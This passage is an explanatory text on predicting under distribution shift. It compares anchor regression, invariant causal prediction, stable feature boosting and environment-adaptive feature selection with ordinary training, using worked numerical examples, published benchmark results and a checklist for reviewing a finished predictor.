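In the dust example, much weaker shifts are enough to justify dropping the test. If c can be 0, so that a broken machine reports pure noise, then no linear predictor has a worst-case error below 1. But if c always lies between 0.5 and 1.5, the causal predictor gives up accuracy to guard against shifts that don't occur. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the causal predictor is accurate. If exposure explained only 2 per cent of lung damage, the causal predictor would still be minimax optimal, but it would be nearly useless for predicting lung damage.

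### Protecting against shifts of limited size

Rothenhäusler and colleagues designed anchor regression for cases where shifts happen but have a limited size. An anchor is a variable that none of the others influence and that makes the data differ between groups, such as a label for the hospital. When the anchor is a label of this kind, the method chooses coefficients that minimise

(average squared deviation of the prediction errors from their hospital's mean error) + γ · (average squared mean error of the hospitals).

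With γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary mean squared error, so the result is least squares. With γ = 0, the method ignores differences between hospitals. As γ grows, the coefficients approach what economists call the instrumental variables estimate, whose mean error is zero at every hospital. This estimate gives the causal effect if the anchor affects Y only through the features.

One of their examples is a version of the poverty problem. H is unrecorded poverty, exposure is X = A + H + noise, and lung damage is Y = X + 2H + noise. H and all noise terms have variance 1, and A is +1 at one training hospital and −1 at the other. The weight on exposure is then (4 + γ)/(2 + γ). The last three columns of the table give the error at a new hospital whose average exposure differs by the stated amount from the midpoint of the two training hospitals' averages.

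| γ | Weight on exposure | No difference | Difference of 1.8 | Difference of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 6.24 | 28 |
| 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 14.33 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 6.06 |
| Infinite (causal effect) | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each row suits a different size of shift. The causal effect is the best of the four only if the difference exceeds about 3.5, well over three times the shift at either training hospital.

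Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that anchor regression's objective equals the worst-case error over a bounded set of shifts. These shifts have the same directions as those between the training environments, and their squared size is at most γ times as large. In the example, γ = 5 covers differences of up to √5, or about 2.24. Choosing γ therefore means saying how much further apart future hospitals may be than past ones. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025), which applies the method to intensive-care records, interprets γ in the same way. The training data can't determine γ, because γ depends on hospitals nobody has seen.

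The guarantee still holds if the anchor acts directly on Y or on a hidden variable, but the method then no longer finds the causal effect, which may be a bad predictor in that case. Suppose the hospitals differ in average poverty instead of exposure, so that X = H + noise and the average of H shifts by t. The causal predictor "Y = X" then has an error of 5 + 4t². The weight on exposure that withstands arbitrarily strong shifts is 3, three times the causal effect. Its error is 5 whatever t is, because a rise in poverty raises Y by three times as much as it raises X.

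Another limitation of anchor regression is that it protects only against shifts in averages, because it penalises differences in mean errors. In the dust example, all variables have mean zero at every hospital, and only the scale of the test and the spread of exposure change. The mean error of any linear predictor is therefore zero at every hospital, so the penalty is zero and anchor regression gives the least-squares answer for every positive γ.

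### When the anchor is measured badly

Sometimes the variable that shifts is known but poorly recorded. For example, a hospital may have only a patient's rough statement of their income. Oberst, Thams and colleagues (2021), in *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance*, study what happens when the analyst uses such a noisy proxy in place of the anchor.

With one proxy, the method still protects against bounded shifts, but a smaller set than intended. Suppose the anchor A has variance 1, and let ρ be the share of the proxy's variance that comes from A. The set contains shifts of squared size up to 1 + (γ − 1)ρ. If half the proxy's variance is noise, γ = 5 covers shifts of squared size up to 3 instead of 5. The analyst could compensate with a larger γ if ρ were known, but the training data generally don't determine ρ.

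Two proxies, W and Z, solve the problem if their noises are independent. For a single anchor, let R be the prediction error. Oberst and colleagues replace the usual penalty with

E[RW] · E[RZ] / E[WZ],

where E denotes an average. Noise in W inflates the average of W² but not the average of W times Z, so it drops out, and the full guarantee returns. If several anchors shift, each must leave a trace in both proxies. Two proxies for income would give no protection against a shift in age.

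The analyst needs the proxies only for training. Oberst and colleagues also describe a targeted version for an analyst who has some idea of how the data will shift. The set of shifts it covers need not be centred on the training average, so it can include, say, a move to poorer districts without also including a move to richer ones.

### A test on sixteen prediction tasks

None of these results shows how strong real shifts are. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared feature sets on 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset had natural environments, such as states or groups of people, and Nastl and Hardt held some of these back for testing.

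Nobody knows the true causal graphs for such data, so Nastl and Hardt sorted the features using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. "Arguably causal" features include the causal ones, plus features that may be either causes or effects of the outcome and features whose influence on it is plausible but uncertain. Anticausal features are almost certainly effects of the outcome.

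In the diabetes task, for example, education, former smoking, sex and marital status counted as causal. Obesity, diet and exercise were only arguably causal, because people often change their habits after a diagnosis. High blood pressure and heart disease counted as anticausal.

| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
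| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

For each feature set, they trained models with a range of standard methods and selected among them by accuracy on validation data from the training environments. In all 16 tasks, models with all features had the highest accuracy, to within error bars, in both the training environments and the new ones. Models with the arguably causal features came next, and models with the causal features came last.

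Using only causal features generally did not reduce the accuracy lost in a new environment. The loss was significantly smaller with all features in seven tasks. It was smaller with causal features only in the hospital mortality task, where the causal model predicted the more common outcome for everyone. Causal models made essentially this same constant prediction in seven of the 16 tasks.

In all five tasks that had anticausal features, adding them to the causal or arguably causal features improved accuracy in the new environments. This is the most surprising result, because on their own the anticausal features predicted no better than a constant guess in the training environments, and in two of the tasks they did extremely badly in the new ones.

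Nastl and Hardt also tested methods meant to find stable features automatically. In the eight tasks with enough training environments, IRM and related methods never outperformed standard models that used the arguably causal features. They ran ICP on six tasks, and it identified possible causes in only one.

They then checked whether misclassified features could explain the outcome. Removing causal features one at a time, adding features one at a time to the arguably causal set, and testing 500 random subsets per task changed little. The exception was predicting whether pupils answer a question correctly, where dropping the feature for the skill being tested improved accuracy in new environments. That feature is almost certainly a cause of the outcome, so this exception doesn't favour causal predictors either.

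### Why all features did better

Nastl and Hardt accept the theorem but doubt that its assumptions hold in data of this kind. They point out that social scientists rarely expect causal effects to be the same everywhere. Smaller classes may have improved teaching in Tennessee, for instance, but had much less effect in California. If the mechanism for Y differs between places, the guarantee for the causal predictor no longer holds. They conclude that it is now up to supporters of causal methods to produce real datasets on which those methods succeed.

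One can also accept all their measurements but draw a narrower conclusion, because the experiment tested incomplete sets of causes under shifts that may have been mild. Four features can't include every cause of diabetes, and the theorem gives no guarantee for a predictor that uses only some of the direct causes. In their own synthetic experiments, Nastl and Hardt found that causal features do best only under a strong shift.

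Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, work out how missing causes can produce this pattern. In terms of the dust example, let C2 be recorded exposure, C1 unrecorded smoking, and X the number of smoking breaks a worker takes. Dusty halls allow fewer breaks, so

Y = C1 + C2 + noise,
X = C1 − C2 + noise,

where C1, C2 and both noise terms have variance 1. Breaks don't cause lung damage in this model, but they indicate how much a worker smokes. Least squares in the training environment gives the predictor C2 if only exposure is available, and 1.5 C2 + 0.5 X if breaks are too.

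| New environment | Error with exposure only | Error with exposure and breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 2 | 1.5 |
| Average smoking one unit higher | 3 | 1.75 |
| Smoking varies more (variance 5) | 6 | 2.5 |
| Breaks recorded less accurately (noise variance 5) | 2 | 2.5 |

In the middle two rows, the shift acts on a cause of Y, and dropping the non-causal feature makes the damage worse. The causal feature set is better only when something disrupts the link between smoking and breaks. This could explain why anticausal features helped Nastl and Hardt's models. High blood pressure, for example, may carry information about unrecorded causes of diabetes.

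Nastl and Hardt suggest another explanation. If every environment is a positive reweighting of every other, meaning the same cases occur everywhere but in different proportions, the best classifier in one is the best in all. As worded, this is too broad, because it holds if the weights depend only on the features but can fail if they also depend on the outcome. In the earlier cough example, the best guess for a patient with a cough changed once the disease became rarer.

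A third possible explanation for why ordinary training succeeds is that most features in tables are causes of the outcome. *When Shift Happens* (2025) tested this on synthetic data with 50 features, varying the shares that were causes and effects of the outcome. Standard methods still performed well when many features were effects, although no method was best throughout. So ordinary training doesn't seem to succeed mainly because the features are causes.

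*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* gives two reasons for the poor record of invariant methods. The available environments usually don't identify the invariant features, and even when they do, those features may predict weakly in the target domain.

The experiment can't show whether its results come from a changing mechanism for Y, missing causes or mild shifts. This hardly matters to someone with a similar table of survey or hospital data and no particular shift in mind, because using all the features is the better choice under each explanation. It matters more to someone who expects a specific mechanism to break. Nastl and Hardt mention two cases where causal methods may help, both with a changing mechanism that people can name: predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals, and predicting hospital deaths after a change in the clinical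 computer system.

### Using stable features to correct unstable ones

An unstable feature often remains informative in a new environment and only needs a different weight, as the breathing test did at c = −1. With labelled cases from the new hospital, refitting the weights would be easy. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood et al., 2023) shows how to refit them with unlabelled cases.

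In one simulation, Y is a fair coin toss. The stable feature matches Y in 75 per cent of cases in every environment. The unstable feature matches Y in 95 per cent of cases in one training environment and 70 per cent in the other, but in only 10 per cent in the test environment, where Y is unobserved.

The two features agree in 30 per cent of the test cases, which is enough to work out the unstable feature's reliability if the two features' errors are independent. If the unstable feature matches Y with probability m, the two agree with probability 0.75m + 0.25(1 − m). Setting this equal to 0.3 gives m = 0.1, so the best rule is to predict the opposite of the unstable feature, which is right 90 per cent of the time.

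Their algorithm, stable feature boosting (SFB), generalises this calculation:

1. In the training environments, learn a stable predictor, along with other features that are independent of the stable ones given Y.
2. In the new environment, use the stable predictor to give each case a provisional label.
3. Train a second predictor to guess the provisional labels from the unstable features.
4. Correct the second predictor for the errors in the provisional labels, and combine it with the stable one.

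For a label that is 0 or 1, the correction in step 4 is

P(Y = 1 given the unstable features) = (q + ε0 − 1)/(ε0 + ε1 − 1),

where q is the probability that the provisional label is 1 given those features, and ε0 and ε1 are the shares of true 0s and 1s that receive the right provisional label. In the example, a case whose unstable feature is 1 has q = 0.3, and both shares are 0.75, so the result is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. The stable predictor can be barely better than chance and the method will still find the right answer, given enough unlabelled cases.

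| Method | Coin-toss simulation | Colored MNIST | PACS, photographs | PACS, sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 9.9% | 27.9% | 93.0% | 65.4% |
| IRM | 74.9% | 69.7% | 93.3% | 65.6% |
| SFB before adapting | 74.7% | 70.6% | 93.7% | 69.7% |
| SFB | 89.2% | 88.1% | 95.8% | 71.8% |

On Colored MNIST, SFB came close to the 89.9 per cent reached by a model trained on labelled test data, so it used colour almost as well as possible. On PACS, it gained only about two points over its unadapted version, and on a medical image dataset all methods performed about equally well once tuned.

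The method needs a stable predictor with accurate probabilities, so it doesn't solve the problem of finding stable features. It also needs the two kinds of feature to be independent given Y, which unlabelled cases can't confirm. Suppose the stable feature is right in 75 per cent of cases, and the unstable feature is right in half of those cases and in all the cases where the stable one is wrong. The features then agree in 37.5 per cent of cases, and the calculation gives m = 0.25, so the method would reverse the unstable feature even though it matches Y in 62.5 per cent of cases. Eastwood and colleagues did get good results, with 88.6 per cent accuracy, in a simulation that violated the independence condition, but they suggest that the violation was weak in the test environment.

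### Choosing features for each environment

Zuo and Wang propose a more limited kind of adaptation, which fixes the weights in advance and changes only which features the model uses. Their method, environment-adaptive covariate selection (EACS), works as follows:

1. Fit one predictor for each candidate set of features, using the pooled training data.
2. Summarise the features in each training environment, for example by their variances and correlations.
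3. Measure every predictor's error in every training environment, and learn a rule that picks a predictor, or a weighted average of several, from the summary.
4. In a new environment, compute the summary from unlabelled cases and apply the rule.

In the smoking example, inaccurate records of breaks raise the variance of X and weaken its correlation with exposure. A rule trained on environments where this happened can drop X when the same changes appear.

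Zuo and Wang tested EACS on hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, with each day as an environment, and on income data from the American census, with each state as an environment. The contextual predictor in the table uses the same summaries, but all its weights can vary with them.

| Method | Bicycle rentals, error | Income, error |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares, all features | 35.08 | 0.6165 |
| Anchor regression | 35.10 | 0.6153 |
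| ICP | 47.44 | – |
| EACS | 33.78 | 0.6140 |
| Contextual predictor | 30.37 | 0.6134 |

ICP identified no feature as a cause of bicycle rentals, so it always predicted the average. Tuning anchor regression on held-out days gave γ = 1 every time, which made its results nearly the same as those of least squares. EACS reduced the error by about 4 per cent on the bicycle data, and its gain on the income data was small compared with the variation between groups of states.

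The contextual predictor did better on both, but it is riskier when the test data are unlike the training data. When Zuo and Wang replaced its learned summary of the income data with a fixed one, its error in Alaska was 24.11, compared with 0.89 for EACS and 0.78 for least squares, because Alaska's summary lay far outside the range of the training states' summaries. EACS can only choose among or average existing predictors, which limits how large its error can get.

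EACS needs a batch of cases from the new environment, so it can't make a prediction for a single patient at an unknown hospital. It also needs training environments in which the unstable relation did not hold, or it can't learn when to drop the feature.

Even with many such environments, unlabelled data may not be enough. In the last two rows of the smoking table, either smoking varies more or the records of breaks are less accurate. Both changes raise the variance of X by 4 and leave its covariance with exposure the same, so if the variables are Gaussian, the unlabelled data have the same distribution in both cases. But dropping X raises the error from 2.5 to 6 in the first case and lowers it from 2.5 to 2 in the second. Zuo and Wang conclude that no rule based on unlabelled features can choose correctly in both. Choosing correctly requires knowing whether people's habits or the record-keeping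 changed.

### What a few labels add

A small number of labelled cases from the new environment can resolve this ambiguity. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* examines how many are needed to choose among linear predictors already trained on plentiful older data. The analyst derives these candidates from partial causal knowledge. For example, the analyst may know that exposure is safe to use but not whether the new hospital has changed its breathing test.

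The answer depends on the margin, the difference between the candidates' errors in the new environment. Up to constants, the number of labelled cases must be at least

log(number of candidates) / margin.

At c = −1, the predictors X1 and 0.5 X1 + 0.5 X2 differ in error by 2.5, and at c = 0.4 by only 0.02, so finding the better one takes about 125 times as many labelled patients at c = 0.4. Comparing the candidates' errors on the new patients can require far more, because the number needed grows as 1/margin², so the paper uses a more careful procedure that combines the candidates. It also proves that no method can succeed with fewer patients than the formula requires, even with unlimited data from the old environments.

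Causal knowledge therefore saves the most labels when the shift is large. When the predictors perform almost equally well, the analyst may be unable to tell which is better, but choosing the worse one adds little error.

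## Checking the assumptions and the finished predictor

Labelled cases from the new setting are the best check on a predictor, but a reviewer often has to approve the predictor before any such cases exist. Until then, the reviewer can only examine the assumptions behind it. Data can refute each of the main assumptions but can't confirm any of them.

### What would refute each assumption

| Assumption | Observation that refutes it | What can stay hidden |
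|---|---|---|
| Nothing acted on Y's mechanism in the training environments | Given all of Y's parents, Y has a different distribution in two environments | A change at feature values that occur in only one environment |
| The data include all of Y's parents | A variable that can't be an effect of Y still helps to predict Y when the supposed parents are known | A missing parent that no recorded variable reflects |
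| The environments differ enough | A known effect of Y is in a set that passes the invariance test, or a known cause is missing from one | An effect that nobody has recognised as one |
| The new setting lies inside the shift set | The features there differ in a way that the shift set excludes | A change in Y given the features, until outcomes arrive |

If every set of variables fails the invariance test, Y's mechanism may have changed or, as Zuo and Wang point out, an unrecorded parent of Y may have changed. Suppose that, at a given dust exposure, 10 per cent of non-smokers and 50 per cent of smokers have lung damage at every hospital. If 20 per cent of patients smoke at one hospital and 60 per cent at another, the damage rates at that exposure are 18 and 34 per cent. Without smoking records, a reviewer could easily conclude that dust is more harmful at the second hospital. Asking a sample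 of patients whether they smoke would help, because it would show that smokers have the same damage rate at both hospitals, as do non-smokers.

The comparison also needs overlap in dust exposure between hospitals. If one hospital treats only office workers and another only miners, no exposure level occurs at both, so the effect of dust could differ between the hospitals without anyone being able to detect it.

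Unlabelled cases can refute the last assumption in the table. In the dust example, the average breathing-test reading rises by c for each unit of exposure. If the shift set allows only exposure to vary, a new hospital where readings fall as exposure rises is outside that set. But if exposure is the only feature, unlabelled records cannot show a change in how dust affects the lungs.

### Why training data can't settle what happens to Y later

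Suppose lung damage follows Y = X1 + U at twenty hospitals. Next year a twenty-first hospital introduces a drug that halves the effect of dust, X1, so that Y = 0.5 X1 + U there. The records from the first twenty are the same whether or not this happens, so no test on those records can show whether Y's mechanism will change.

Past stability is still some evidence if new hospitals are random draws from the same population as old ones. If none of twenty randomly chosen hospitals has a different mechanism, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that at most 14 per cent of all hospitals do. With three hospitals, the bound is 63 per cent. But the random-draw assumption rules out new drugs, new policies and anything else that none of the past hospitals could have had.

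Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) likewise argue in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that each learning method assumes some kind of invariance that nobody can test in advance. This includes ERM, which assumes that nothing changes. They compare these assumptions to Newton's theory of gravitation, which nobody could prove but which long resisted attempts to refute it.

### Model selection as a source of knowledge

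Every learning method has settings to choose, such as the penalty weight λ. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that choosing them requires assumptions about the new environment, just as training does, so a method without a selection rule is incomplete. They trained 45,900 networks to compare ERM with eight other methods on seven image datasets, using the same search over settings for each method and three selection rules.

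| Data used to choose the settings | What the rule assumes | ERM, average | Best other method, average | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out cases from the training environments | New cases resemble the training cases | 67.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training environment in turn, left out of training | Old and new environments come from one population | 63.8% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
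| Cases from the test environment | Labelled test cases are available | 68.9% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

No method beat ERM's average by even one percentage point under any selection rule. On Colored MNIST, IRM had a large advantage only when the researchers chose its settings with test data. These figures average over three choices of test environment. When the test environment is the one with reversed colour, colour is the stronger signal in the two remaining environments, so a network that follows colour scores about 85 per cent on held-out training data, compared with at most 75 for one that follows shape. Even if IRM produces a network that ignores colour, an analyst who selects by validation accuracy will reject it. Holding out one training environment at a time doesn't help, because colour also predicts better than shape in each of them.

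Kaur and colleagues tuned every method on data that followed the test distribution, so their comparison between constraints is still fair. But a correct causal graph doesn't determine the settings, so some of the necessary knowledge came from the test environment. This matters less for the right constraint, because its accuracy hardly depended on λ.

Even a few labelled test cases contain a lot of this knowledge. The two coin-toss processes produce identical pooled data, but twenty labelled test cases would probably be enough to tell them apart. If process one generated the cases, X1 would be right in about 15 and X2 in about 2. If process two generated them, X1 would be right in about 2 and X2 in about 17. A researcher who tunes on such cases is therefore using information about the process that the training data could not provide.

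Recent comparisons have not overturned the 2020 result. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) tuned hyperparameters on validation data from the training environments, and none of the alternative training objectives significantly outperformed ERM. In one of its two test settings, several did significantly worse. The strongest competitor, a refined version of ERM called ERM++, scored 0.8 points higher than ERM, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) still cites the 2020 finding as the reason for its benchmark.

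*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports a method that does better than ERM on most shifts between the image styles of PACS. The method also receives a short description of each style, such as "a pencil sketch", which is information that ordinary ERM lacks. Its advantage tended to shrink as the networks got larger.

Researchers are still working on how to select a model. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) studies when to stop training, using 540 training runs with 51 saved versions of the network in each. Its main rule was developed on one dataset and then kept unchanged for two others. The paper calls the results from one part of the comparison exploratory because that part was not fixed in advance. The reviewer of any finished predictor should ask for the same disclosure.

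Pretraining can also give a network information about the test setting. A network pretrained on millions of labelled photographs may already have learned to recognise objects in the supposedly new style. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) recommends training from scratch or pretraining without labels, and using several test environments.

### Invariance tests that reject too often

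ICP's guarantee holds only if its test rarely rejects the true parents of Y. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* measured how often several tests reject them on simulated data with five environments and 2,000 records. The nominal rate of such rejections was 5 per cent. In the table, "linear" and "saturating" describe the equation for Y, and the last two columns give the share of wrong sets that each test rejected.

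| Test | True parents rejected, linear | True parents rejected, saturating | Sets missing a parent rejected | Sets with an effect of Y rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare cases with similar predicted Y | 49.3% | 24.0% | 98% | 81% |
| Generalised covariance measure | 100% | 97.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Flexible regression, no grouping | 6.0% | 16.0% | 100% | 86% |
| Flexible regression, cases grouped by features | 6.7% | 8.7% | 100% | 28% |

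The tests in the top two rows both fail badly, though they are natural choices. The first fits a regression to the pooled data and compares the errors of cases with similar predictions. But two patients can have the same predicted lung damage, one because of dust and the other because of smoking. If the regression is slightly wrong about dust and one hospital has more miners, the errors differ between hospitals even though Y's mechanism is the same in both.

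The generalised covariance measure predicts both the outcome and the environment from the features, then checks whether the two sets of errors are correlated. When the environments differ strongly, the features nearly identify the environment a case came from, and the estimate of the environment's probability is then too inaccurate for the test to work. Weakening the regression's penalty lowered the false-rejection rate only to 13.3 per cent.

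ICP needs environments that differ, but large differences make some tests unreliable. If a test rejects the true parents 49 per cent of the time, ICP's bound on the chance of a false claim rises from 5 to 49 per cent. If the test always rejects them, the analyst may wrongly conclude that something acted on Y.

Patel chose the test in the last row, which comes close to the nominal rate but usually fails to reject a set that contains an effect of Y. All these figures come from synthetic data. Attempts to build a benchmark from real data lost calibration because of the benchmark's design.

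An analyst can run a similar check on real features by keeping the features and environment labels, simulating Y from one fixed equation, and counting how often the test rejects the variables in that equation. The analyst can then add a simulated effect of Y whose mechanism changes between environments, and count how often the test detects the change.

### Why passing a test is weak evidence

A test may fail to reject invariance because it has too little data. In process one, X2 matches Y in 80 per cent of cases in one environment and 90 per cent in the other. With 50 cases from each, the standard error of the difference is 7 percentage points, so a test at the 5 per cent level misses the instability about 70 per cent of the time. With 500 cases from each, the miss rate falls below 1 per cent.

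Patel's simulation with 1,000 variables shows the same problem when there are many sets to test. The ten variables left after screening form 210 sets of four, at most one of which could be the four true parents. With 500 records, the test accepted an average of 25 of these sets and 0.8 of the ten single variables, even though no single variable could be the full set of parents. With 2,000 records, it accepted four of the sets and none of the single variables.

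A confidence interval is therefore more informative than a passed test. If the match rates at two hospitals differ by 4 points with 50 cases from each, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −10 to 18 points. A reviewer can then ask whether the predictor would still work if the difference were 18 points.

### Benchmarks that can't reveal the problem

On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate on the training distribution are also more accurate on the shifted one, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that these benchmarks lack the shifts under which spurious features would do harm, so the pattern is not evidence that such features do little harm in practice.

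With the coloured digits, for example, suppose one model predicts from shape and is right 75 per cent of the time everywhere, while another predicts from colour and is right 85 per cent of the time in training.

| How often colour matches the label in the test | Shape model | Colour model |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% | 80% |
| 70% | 75% | 70% |
| 10% | 75% | 10% |

In the first row, the relation between colour and label has weakened, but the colour model is still more accurate. A benchmark built on that shift would rank the two models in the same order as the training data does, and so would favour reliance on colour. Only a test environment where colour matches the label less than 75 per cent of the time can reveal that reliance.

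The choice of training environments matters too. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (*TCRI*, 2022) starts from the usual Colored MNIST environments, where colour matches the label 90, 80 and 10 per cent of the time. Adding a fourth environment with a 70 per cent match still left a large gap between the worst environment and the typical one, while adding one with a 20 per cent match instead nearly closed it. This is probably because, when the 10 per cent environment is held out for testing, colour matches the label in 80 per cent of the pooled training data in the first case and 63 per cent in the second. Colour predicts the label better than shape does at 80 per cent, but worse at 63.

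Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on spurious features, and find that most leading datasets still show accuracy on the line. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, they examined datasets from DomainBed, the collection that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used. The near-tie between ERM and other methods on DomainBed is therefore weak evidence of how they compare under shifts that reverse a correlation.

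A benchmark on which ERM wins may still be informative about the shifts that people usually face. If a dataset comes from a change that a hospital actually went through, and ERM did best, that is a good reason to use ERM for similar changes. The tests by Nastl and Hardt are useful for the same reason. Discarding every benchmark on which ERM wins would also risk circularity, because only those that favour its rivals would remain. It is safer to judge a benchmark by how its shift arose. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic.

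An average can also hide the failure. Suppose a model that relies on backgrounds is right on 95 per cent of ordinary photographs and 40 per cent of unusual ones, which make up 30 per cent of the test set. Its average is 78.5 per cent, which beats a model that scores 75 per cent on both kinds. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard benchmarks for subsets where models with higher training-distribution accuracy did worse. They found some, occasionally covering more than half of the test set. A search like this will find some small subsets by chance, so large, coherent ones are better evidence.

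*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to produce a negative relation between the two accuracies. Such a relation therefore doesn't prove that spurious features are to blame.

### Looking for spurious features in a trained model

A reviewer may receive a finished model and have no say in how it was trained. Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026), in *From Training to Deployment*, propose a check for this case, the normalised sensitivity ratio (NSR). It needs data from at least three environments, one of which serves as the reference. For each feature:

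1. In every other environment, replace the feature's values with random draws from the reference environment, and leave the other features alone.
2. Record the average absolute change in the model's output.
3. Divide the variance of these averages across environments by the square of their mean.

The method treats a ratio of zero as a sign of a causal feature and a positive ratio as a sign of a spurious one. Vlontzos and colleagues prove that this works for linear models if the environments shift the averages of the spurious features by different amounts and leave the distribution of the causal features unchanged.

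For a linear model, the ratio depends only on how each feature is distributed in each environment, because the model's weight cancels out and the calculation doesn't use Y. The following table gives the ratios for the dust example, with hospital 1 as the reference and a weight of 1 on each feature.

| Feature | Change at hospital 2 | Change at hospital 3 | NSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure, same distribution everywhere | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0 |
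| Test that reads 2 too high at hospital 2 and 4 too high at hospital 3 | 2.57 | 4.11 | 0.05 |
| Test with a reversed scale at hospital 3 | 1.95 | 1.95 | 0 |
| Exposure, with variance 4 instead of 1 at hospital 3 | 1.13 | 1.78 | 0.05 |

The check gives the intended result in the top two rows. In the third, the readings have the same distribution on either scale, so the check misses the shift that made the two-feature predictor worse than guessing. In the last row, it flags a cause whose effect never changed. Vlontzos and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't cover such cases.

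The proof also assumes that spurious features depend on the causes of Y but not on Y itself. Once the causes are known, these features add no information about Y, so least squares with enough data would give them no weight. The theorem doesn't cover effects of Y, such as the breathing test, which are the more serious danger.

They recommend three checks before using the ratio: the averages of the presumed causal features should be stable, the shift should run along a few directions, and the shift should be at least about as large as the variation within environments. The first check requires the reviewer to have some idea which features are causal. When shifts are weak, the ratio shrinks with the fourth power of their size, so halving a shift divides the ratio by about 16.

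A further proposition compares the ratio with IRM and ICP. Suppose the spurious feature's average shifts by 1, −1 and 0 in three environments, and the third is the reference. The other two are each one unit from the reference, so the ratio is zero and misses the shift. IRM's penalty detects it because the squared shifts (1, 1 and 0) differ. If the shifts are instead −1, 1 and 1, the distances from the reference are 2 and 0, so the ratio detects the shift, but IRM's penalty misses it because the squared shifts are all 1.

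Vlontzos and colleagues conclude that each of the three methods detects shifts that the others miss. Their own conditions support this only for the ratio and IRM, because ICP detects a feature whenever its shifts differ at all, as they do in both examples. Whether the ratio fails also depends on which environment is the reference. With the first environment as the reference, the distances in the first example are 2 and 1. Vlontzos and colleagues suggest taking the highest ratio over all references.

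The evidence from real data is weak. On a bicycle rental dataset, where eight of the twelve features were counted as causal, the best versions of the method had a precision of 0.75 among their top seven features, compared with 0.67 for random picks. Temperature was one of the eight, but its average differed by 6 to 9 °C between environments, which violates the method's main condition. On a wine dataset, precision was between 0.50 and 0.57, about the same as chance. A low ratio is no reason to trust a feature, though a high one is a reason to ask how the feature arose.

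### A checklist for the reviewer

1. List the mechanisms that may change in the new setting, and ask someone who knows that setting whether Y's could be among them.
2. List the known causes of Y and mark those that the data omit.
3. Check that the environments overlap, and that the invariance test rejects sets containing known effects of Y or lacking known causes.
4. Measure the test's false-rejection rate and its power on simulated outcomes, and ask for confidence intervals as well as passes.
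5. Find out which data the developers used to choose settings and stopping points, and discount results tuned on the test environment.
6. Compare the predictor with an equally well-tuned ERM model under a shift that breaks the suspected relation, and look at subgroups as well as the average.
7. Before deployment, set an error level at which to withdraw the predictor, and keep collecting labelled cases to measure it.
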